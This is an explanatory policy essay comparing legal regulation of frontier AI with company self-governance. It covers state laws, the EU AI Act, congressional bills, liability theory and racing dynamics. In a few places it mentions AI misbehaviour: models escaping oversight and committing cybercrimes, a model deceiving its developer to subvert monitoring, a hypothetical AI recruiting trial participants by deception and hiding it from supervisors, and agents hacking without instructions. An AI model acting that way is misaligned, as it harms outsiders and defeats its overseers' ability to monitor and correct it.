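# When AI development should be regulated and when it should be left to companies: the candidate principles and the objections to them

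## Regulation, self-governance and the forms between them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes these systems as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced systems". The definition is relative, so a model can stop counting as frontier AI when better ones appear. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such systems. For most of the technology's short history, those companies alone decided how to test a model, when to release it and what to do if a test went badly.

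Governments began to take over some of those decisions in 2023. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and industry frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. That September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier models, and a year later he signed a milder one, SB 53. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The federal government has mostly pushed against regulation, and an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws. Yet in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House briefly explored reviewing such models before release. Governments and companies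 still disagree about which parts of frontier development the law should govern and which it can leave to company policy.

### A scale of forms

A mandatory rule is a legal requirement, and anyone who breaks it can be penalized or made to stop the activity. Self-governance means limits a company sets for itself and can change without anyone else's permission. Several forms lie between the two, and they differ in who writes the rule, who checks that the company follows it, and what happens if it doesn't.

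| Form | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | The company | The company's own staff | Whatever management decides; outsiders may never learn of it |
| Public pledge | The company, alone or with others | Journalists, researchers, rivals | Damage to reputation |
| Pledge with outside audit | The company | An auditor whom the company admits | A critical finding, public only if the terms allow it |
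| Disclosure law | The legislature, as to what the company must reveal | A public authority and the readers of the disclosures | A fine for silence or falsehood, but none for the risky conduct itself |
| Enforced self-regulation | The company, on subjects that the law lists | A public authority | A fine for breaking the company's own rule |
| Self-regulatory organisation | An industry-funded body under government supervision | The body's examiners | Fines or expulsion |
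| Licence | The legislature or an agency | The agency, before the activity starts | Refusal or loss of permission |
| Prohibition | The legislature | Regulators and courts | An order to stop, fines, sometimes criminal penalties |

Frontier developers already use the weaker forms. Each major developer publishes a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In May 2024 leading companies signed a pledge called the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and CSIS counts 20 signatories. Five developers have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, evaluate models before release. The White House accord of September 2026 added a promise to hire outside auditors. A company could withdraw from the Seoul pledge, the testing agreements or the accord without a statutory penalty. Safety frameworks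 were also voluntary at first, but since January 2026 California law has required the largest developers to publish one and comply with it.

The familiar examples of the stronger forms come from other industries. American stockbrokers pay for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for them and can expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Drug makers need a regulator's approval before they sell a new medicine. AI law does include prohibitions, though they apply to particular applications. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, explains that the EU AI Act bans systems in its "unacceptable" risk category.

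Enforced self-regulation is hard to place on the scale between self-governance and regulation. The company writes the rule, as it does under self-governance, but is fined for breaking it, as under ordinary law. If the company may also rewrite the rule when it likes, the fine only holds it to what it promised, so it can comply by setting itself a low standard and meeting it.

How specific a rule is matters as much as who writes it. A licensing agency could require a system to be "safe and secure", or to pass a named test under a named protocol. Schuett and colleagues write that specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. For frontier AI, they recommend starting with mandatory principles under close supervision and moving towards detailed rules later.

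Schuett and colleagues base that advice on explicit assumptions. They assume that developers know best how to invent safety practices, but have incentives that do not match the public interest. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information, but are better at judging whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing detailed rules themselves. Even if that is true, a regulator with too little expertise might do both jobs badly, so they want governments to build regulatory capacity urgently. They also concede that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more detailed rules from the start.

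### Development, release and use

A rule can restrict a model's development, its release or its uses. Development covers training and the company's internal use of the model. Release is when outsiders get access. Uses include screening job applicants and setting bail.

Rules about how AI is used suit systems whose dangers depend on the setting. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cites a tool for predicting sepsis, used at hundreds of American hospitals, that missed two thirds of cases according to a 2021 study. A legislature can address that by regulating which tools hospitals may rely on. The EU AI Act takes this approach to "high-risk" systems, whose providers must pass a conformity assessment before selling them. A general-purpose model is harder to regulate by use, because nobody can list its uses in advance and a rule about permitted applications will not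 deter a person who wants help with a weapon.

Rules on release cover that person's supplier, but they apply too late to prevent some dangers. Thieves can steal a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) before the model is released. A company can also run an unreleased model on its own systems for months, and the model could evade its developers' control there. Only a rule on development covers these cases. It is also the most intrusive kind of rule, because it applies to a company's internal work on products that may never be released.

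A model's release can also be limited to certain people. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked access to Mythos and a related Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen. The order was binding, even though the administration that issued it otherwise opposed AI regulation.

### Where the line runs in December 2026

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The enacted text, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies above set levels of training computation and revenue. Such a company must:

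- publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, among them its capability thresholds, its mitigations, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, and comply with it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
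- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. It therefore covers development as well as release, though mostly through rules about information. It is both a disclosure law and a form of enforced self-regulation, because a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can change the framework without anyone's approval, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The statute sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. For a company at the law's revenue floor of $500 million a year, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and the percentage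 is lower for companies with higher revenue.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that hurts nobody would generally not count, unless the model had deceived its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats most of California's requirements but shortens the ordinary deadline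 for incident reports to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. It also lets an office within the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, with developers covering the cost.

One clause in the New York law is in substance a registration requirement, though it resembles a licence. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the clause does not require a safety finding before a developer can file. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

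Illinois's SB 315 requires evaluation by an outside party, while California and New York only require developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. CSIS observes that the strictest state bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. The state laws therefore show that legislatures can write existing practice into statute, but they give little evidence yet on whether a statute can make a frontier company do something expensive that it would otherwise have refused.

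The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate those risks, secure the model and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by restricting or recalling a model, or by fining its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, dealt mainly with the timetable for high-risk uses and left the core model duties in place. According to CSIS, the European regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm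 than any American state law, although the Act does not mandate third-party evaluation.

The United States has no federal statute on frontier development. Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported. Eleven cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The main proposals differ a good deal in where they sit on the scale:

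- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan back across party lines, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates its introduction to 23 July. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add language on containing models, which would bring it further into development, as Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported.
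- A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal propose a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems (S. 2938).
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" that a human can activate. SB 1047 contained a shutdown duty as well, and the newer laws in California, New York and Illinois all omit it.

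The obstacles are partly procedural. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and in September House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The other obstacle is deciding what happens to the state laws. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have suspended state rules for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress has enacted none of these proposals.

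### What a usable principle must supply

People on every side of these disputes appeal to principles, such as that the law should prevent harm to outsiders or that it should wait for evidence. To settle a case, a principle has to specify what triggers regulation, what the regulation covers, who bears the burden of proof and why law would do better than company policy. Suppose a legislature is considering whether to require developers, before they release a new frontier model, to have an outside laboratory test whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. According to CSIS, New York's legislature included a similar requirement for outside evaluation in the first version of RAISE but removed it after fierce opposition, and California's added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and then dropped it.

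The trigger is the fact that makes the duty apply. It might be the amount of computation used in training, or a worrying result in the company's own tests. A trigger based on computation is easy to check from outside, but it will cover some harmless models. If the trigger depends on in-house tests, the company partly controls whether the rule applies to it.

A rule's scope is who must obey it, at what stage and for which dangers. As drafted, this rule applies only to release, so a company could use an untested model internally for as long as it wished. It also covers biological weapons but not cyberattacks. Anyone who bases the rule on a principle about harm to outsiders would have to justify both limits or remove them.

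The burden of proof decides what happens when the test is inconclusive, as it may often be. An unclear result keeps a model off the market if the developer must show that it is safe, but allows its release if the government must show that it is dangerous. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, took the first position in 2026 when he spoke of models being "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", but the order the White House eventually issued in June set up only voluntary testing. SB 53 requires neither side to prove anything before a release, though its whistleblower protections do assign a burden of proof. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way regardless.

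Advocates of regulation most often leave out the reason for preferring law to self-governance. The value of testing does not by itself show that it should be compulsory, since a company can accept that testing is valuable and do it voluntarily. California's legislature gave a reason for preferring law in the findings at the start of SB 53, which state that the major developers already published frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. This supports a duty to report in a standard form, but it does not by itself support a licence requirement. Supporters of a licence would need to argue that companies with full information, and under public scrutiny, would still release models they should have held back. Any reason for preferring law must also outweigh the drawback that Schuett and colleagues attribute to specific rules. A test written into statute in 2026 may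 be the wrong test by 2028, and a company free to set its own policy could have replaced it sooner.

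## Harm to people outside the company

One reason to prefer law to company policy is that a company has too little incentive to prevent losses that fall on people who are not party to its activities, which economists call externalities. On this principle, the law would regulate risks to those people and let the company manage the risks that it and its customers bear. When a coding assistant deletes a subscriber's files, the subscriber can cancel and the developer loses revenue. But if a model helps someone spread a pathogen, most of the victims will have had no dealings with the developer.

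Customers press a company to make its product safer only if they judge the risks correctly. The law and economics scholar Steven Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that customers who know a product's risks perfectly will pay less for a risky one, which gives the maker a reason to improve it even without legal liability. Buyers of a frontier model are badly placed to judge its risks. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager of a longer white paper, says that even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. The person harmed may also not be the customer. For example, a patient misdiagnosed by a hospital's software did not choose the supplier.

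### The argument and an example

Set out in full, the case for regulating external risks runs as follows:

1. Building or releasing a frontier model creates a risk of harm to people who have no contract with the developer.
2. A developer decides on a precaution by comparing its cost with the loss that the developer itself would avoid.
3. That loss is smaller than the total harm, because outsiders bear the rest.
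4. The developer will therefore decline some precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent.
5. A legal rule could secure those precautions without costing more than it saves.

Few people now dispute the first premise. A September 2026 letter to the Senate from a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cites models that escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. The second premise is a simplification, since executives have consciences and a worldwide catastrophe would hurt them too. But the argument only requires the much weaker claim that companies give their own losses more weight than those of strangers. Most of the serious disagreement is about the fifth premise.

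In an invented example, a precaution costs $2 billion and removes a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $5 trillion, or $5 billion, so paying for the precaution brings society a net gain of $3 billion. But the company is worth $500 billion and cannot lose more than that. Its expected loss from the accident is at most 0.001 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion, so it declines to pay for a precaution that would leave it at least $1.5 billion worse off.

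The company declines the precaution even if the courts work perfectly. If every victim sued and won, the company could still pay only the first $500 billion, so it would lose the same amount in an accident costing $600 billion as in one costing $5 trillion. It would have to be worth $2 trillion before the precaution paid for itself. In an essay for Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil uses the example of a system that kills a million people to argue that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care about still greater harm.

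The result depends on the probability, which nobody can measure with much confidence for a real model. At 0.01 per cent, the expected harm falls to $0.5 billion, and the precaution is not worthwhile for society either.

### Liability instead of rules

An externality leads a company to take too little care, but that does not by itself justify government rules prescribing the care in advance, because a court could make the company pay for the harm afterwards. Weil prefers this approach in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argues that tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, directly addresses the central problem that developers do not bear the risks they create. He contrasts AI with climate change, where a tax is suitable because officials can measure each ton of carbon dioxide but can't trace a particular flood to it. The risk added by an AI developer's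 decision is hard to measure, but the resulting harm will often be traceable to a particular system.

Shavell gives the standard proof that liability can lead companies to take the right level of care. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident causes. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careful, so it bears this whole sum and chooses the level of care that minimises it. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if its care fell short of a standard that the court sets. If the court sets the standard at the level that is best for society, the company meets it.

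A court applying strict liability has to observe only the harm, while a court applying negligence must also work out the right level of care and check what the company did. Under negligence, a careful company does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it engages in too much of the activity. Shavell names research and development as something courts find hard to include in a negligence standard. This matters for frontier AI because the decision whether to train a more capable model may affect the risk more than any safeguard added to it.

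Suppose the accident in the example would do $400 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $0.3 billion would prevent it. The expected harm is $0.4 billion, and the company could pay the damages in full. Strict liability would make the company buy the precaution, even if no official knew it existed.

The Trump administration has taken up a version of this argument. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules.

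### Shavell's four factors

In the proof, liability works because the company can pay and the victims always sue. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

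**Knowledge.** Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company. This is an advantage when the company understands the risk better than the state does, as frontier developers usually do with their own models. Weil adds that regulators are good at enforcing established safety practices but poor at making companies look for new ones, and nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. The advantage is smaller for dangers involving biological and nuclear weapons, because a government may know more about these weapons than any AI company does. Senator Maria Cantwell wants experts at the national laboratories to test powerful models for those dangers.

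**Ability to pay.** The law calls an injurer who cannot pay in full "judgment-proof", and Shavell notes that such an injurer takes too little care and engages in too much risky activity. Large developers can pay for most ordinary accidents but could not pay for a catastrophe. According to Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, catastrophes account for most of the expected harm from AI. If he is right, ordinary liability gives developers too little reason to prevent most of that harm.

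**Escaping suit.** Victims may not be able to find out who harmed them. Shavell proposes raising damages to compensate: if victims succeed in a fraction *q* of cases, courts should award *h*/*q*, where *h* is the harm, so a company that pays one time in four should pay four times the harm. When the harm is very large, this makes the shortage of assets worse. AI harms may be hard to trace to a developer because an attacker may have used several models, or run an open-weight model on private machines and left the developer no record. Weil describes a case in which Meta releases a model openly, Chinese laboratories learn from it, OpenAI hurries in response, and OpenAI's rushed system hurts someone. No court would hold Meta liable for that injury. Stanciuc reports that experts doubt American law covers the harm even in a simpler case, where an AI agent breaks into a computer system without instructions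 to do so.

**Administrative cost.** A liability system costs money only when someone is hurt, while a regulator has to be paid every year. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Regulating frontier AI should be cheap relative to the stakes, because it would cover few companies. Anderljung and colleagues expected the computation for a frontier model to cost upwards of hundreds of millions of dollars, so they thought their proposed rules would probably apply to only a handful of well-resourced developers.

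Liability therefore looks adequate for harms that victims can trace and companies can pay for. The case for rules made in advance is much stronger for catastrophes, mainly because a company may not have enough assets to pay for the damage. Shavell reached a similar conclusion about other industries, finding that liability suits ordinary accidents and direct regulation suits major hazards to health and the environment. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that using both is generally best. Regulators make mistakes because they lack knowledge, and liability is too weak when injurers can escape suit or cannot pay, so each partly makes up for the other's weaknesses.

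### Attempts to repair liability

Defenders of liability have proposed ways to deal with the shortage of assets. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, with the amount rising as their models gain potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer would then start paying for its risks as soon as it deployed a model, and an insurer with money at stake would examine its precautions. In the invented example, an insurer covering the full $5 trillion and charging a fair price would cut the premium by $5 billion if the company took the precaution, so spending $2 billion on it would save the company money.

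But the insurer's assets are limited too. If the law required $100 billion of cover, the company and its insurer could together pay $600 billion, and their combined expected loss would rise only to $0.6 billion. They would need to be able to pay $2 trillion for the precaution to be worth buying. The discount also depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the company is. Shavell shows that when insurers can't observe care, they typically sell partial cover, and the insured company takes less than the ideal amount of care.

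Weil accepts that a developer could not deploy its system if it could find neither an affordable policy nor enough capital to insure itself. Compulsory insurance would then work much like a licence granted by a private underwriter, and Weil calls the scheme "a bit of a hybrid". The legislature would still have to estimate the risk to set the amount of cover. A requirement of $2 trillion might well stop frontier development.

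The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of American nuclear operators and required them to insure up to the cap, which left the public to bear any larger loss. Weil reports that Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should have a subsidiary role, have suggested the act as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that the act suits a technology that regulators know how to make safe, and that applying it to AI would relieve developers of responsibility for the losses they most need a reason to prevent.

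Weil's more original proposal is to make companies pay for catastrophes they risked, even if none happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, recruits people by deception and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants as an extra $20 million each in punitive damages. The company could pay that award, though not the $1 trillion cost of the catastrophe itself.

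The size of the award should depend on how often dangerous systems produce near misses. Under Shavell's rule for injurers who escape suit, a company that ran a $5 billion expected risk should pay $50 billion if one such system in ten produced a near miss. A company worth $500 billion could pay that. If only one system in a thousand produced a near miss, the award would have to be $5 trillion, and the company would again be judgment-proof.

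Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if warnings are unlikely. The incidents of 2026 suggest that some dangerous behaviour appears early, though they don't show that the worst kinds would. The discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* includes a further concession, that companies would have a strong incentive to eliminate the warnings without doing much about the catastrophic risk. The suggested remedy is to give most weight to small harms whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. A jury would then have to estimate how much preventing those harms would reduce the risk of catastrophe, as well as the size of that risk. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the risk too, and before they have seen how a system fails.

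Existing doctrine is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only on proof of malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. A legislature could change both rules, but until one does, the proposal gives companies little reason to act differently.

A company may protect its reputation even where no victim can sue, and this costs the state nothing. But as with liability, the company can lose no more than it is worth, and the $500 billion at stake in the example already includes the value of every customer who would leave. Concern for reputation also restrains a company only if outsiders can find out what happened, and the coalition complains in its letter that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what the models can do.

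Large customers can learn more about an AI system and bargain harder over its terms. A bank can insist on an audit, a warranty or a promise that the developer will cover claims against it. If the bank is itself liable to the people its AI system harms, those terms may protect outsiders as well. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would strengthen this effect. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), developers and the businesses that deploy their systems could each owe a victim the full damages if both contributed to the harm, and contract terms that unreasonably limited liability would have no force. But the bank bargains only over losses it might have to bear. It has no say over a model the developer uses only internally, and a customer who wants to build a weapon will not ask for better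 safeguards.

### The Senate's duty of care

Several bills in Congress would make it easier to hold AI companies liable. The AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would classify AI systems as products, so that people injured by them could sue (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would go further by making developers and operators criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for injurers who cannot pay, since an executive can be sent to prison even after bankruptcy.

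The duty of care that Senate negotiators discussed in September 2026 combines ideas from liability and regulation. In tort law, a duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions, which courts usually enforce after an injury. The Senate proposal would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks", according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). If the government blocked a release, the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products.

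Because the government could act before anyone was hurt, the duty would not depend on a company's ability to pay for a catastrophe. What it required would depend heavily on the meaning of "reasonable", which Reuters could not establish. If a reasonable precaution is one that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, the company in the invented example must spend its $2 billion. If it is one that careful companies already take, the company need not spend the money, because its rivals face the same calculation and will also have declined to. Weil expects a reasonable-care standard in tort to require only well-established practices. The Senate could avoid that result by writing the comparison of costs and harms into the statute, but the commerce secretary would then need credible estimates of both.

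The proposal has made little progress. Stan noted that no text had been published by 14 September. President Trump said that day that existing authorities were adequate. By the end of the month, Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who were negotiating the proposal with Majority Leader John Thune, said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats won both chambers in November. They are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability for the new Congress (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

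### Benefits that spill over

AI benefits people outside the company as well as putting them at risk. A model that helps find a new drug benefits patients who never pay the developer, and other scientists can build on the discovery. A developer that earns only part of the value it creates may build too little, and making it pay for all the harm it causes could lead it to build even less.

Suppose the model in the invented example would earn its developer $3 billion and bring outsiders $10 billion in benefits. Without the precaution, society gains $13 billion and bears $5 billion of expected harm, for a net gain of $8 billion. With the $2 billion precaution, the net gain rises to $11 billion and the developer still makes $1 billion, so a rule requiring it does no damage. If the precaution cost $4 billion, society would still be $1 billion better off with it, but the developer would lose $1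 billion and cancel the project. Society would then lose the $8 billion net gain it would have had without the rule, which is more than the $5 billion of expected harm the rule was meant to prevent.

Weil replies that governments should pay for the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers bear the risks. A subsidy of a little over $1 billion would let the project go ahead with its $4 billion precaution. He argues that letting a company endanger strangers is a badly aimed subsidy, because it rewards risky projects whether or not they benefit the public much. His reply assumes that the government can identify the valuable projects and will pay for them. Where it can't or won't, a regulator would have to count the lost benefits against the rule. Competition between developers complicates the objection, since companies racing for the same market may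 already be building faster than the benefits to outsiders would justify.

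## Competition that penalises caution

A developer may want to take a precaution but be unable to, because a rival that skips it will reach the market sooner. On this principle, the law should require a safeguard when a company would adopt it if its rivals did, but competition prevents it from doing so alone. Companies could be left to decide on any safeguard they would adopt whatever their rivals did.

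In this argument, unlike the one about externalities, the companies themselves lose from the race and may ask the government to stop it. The company in the earlier example would have refused the $2 billion precaution even without competitors, because most of the harm fell on strangers. A legislature can ask each company whether it would accept a duty that also bound its competitors, although a company can safely say yes to a law it expects never to pass.

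### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to develop a model carefully or hurry. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the companies, counting their profits and their own interest in avoiding an accident.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A hurries | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

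If company B is careful, company A gets a payoff of 4 by hurrying and 3 by taking care. If B hurries, A gets 1 by hurrying and 0 by taking care. Hurrying is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both hurry and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't solve it, because each company gains 1 by breaking its promise, whatever the other does.

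Now suppose the law imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that hurries. If its rival takes care, a company now gets 2 by hurrying and 3 by taking care. If its rival hurries, it gets −1 by hurrying and 0 by taking care. Both companies therefore take care and get 3 each, and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would work, because a company gains only 1 by hurrying. In practice that gain may be large, and SB 53's maximum penalty would be a poor deterrent if hurrying brought a company even one extra week of sales.

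The penalty fails if B is outside the jurisdiction, because B's payoffs don't change and it still hurries. A takes care, since 0 is better than −1, but it is worse off than before the penalty, when it got 1.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed an early and fuller version of this idea in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. They found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. The danger also rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A disclosure law that revealed how advanced each company's models were, but not how careful the company was, might therefore make a race more dangerous.

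### Competitors in company policies

Some safety frameworks let a company change its safeguards in response to its rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

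Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The rewritten policy separates measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

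Competition was only part of the explanation Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite. The company also found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and feared that the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible without collective action.

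Its example of such a safeguard was a security standard from the research institute RAND, designed to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND describes the standard as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. But a company with no competitors would need that help too, so the example supports government assistance with security more than a rule to restrain rivals.

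The policy still contains some commitments that depend on competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, which can replace Anthropic's whole research staff or have dramatically accelerated AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safeguards, and delay if necessary. If a careless rival is close behind, which is the case where the careful company in the game gets 0, Anthropic makes no firm commitment and promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

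Anthropic now has to apply these clauses to real models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company recently announced it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Yet Anthropic admits it will often lack the information about rivals that the clauses require.

These documents are better evidence that companies expect caution to put them at a competitive disadvantage than that it has done so. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others carry on, "has not yet arisen". It introduced its stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 without waiting for a law, and describes their cost as reasonable. A company that wants to drop an expensive promise also has a motive to blame its rivals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science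 officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Outside reactions to the rewrite were mixed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments the company had abandoned included one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. But it also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If they did, the rewrite would have helped to cause the race that Anthropic feared.

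### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He wrote that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" and make the risks more acute. Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company could succeed, so that companies would compete on safety. Amodei still defended that strategy but no longer thought it was enough.

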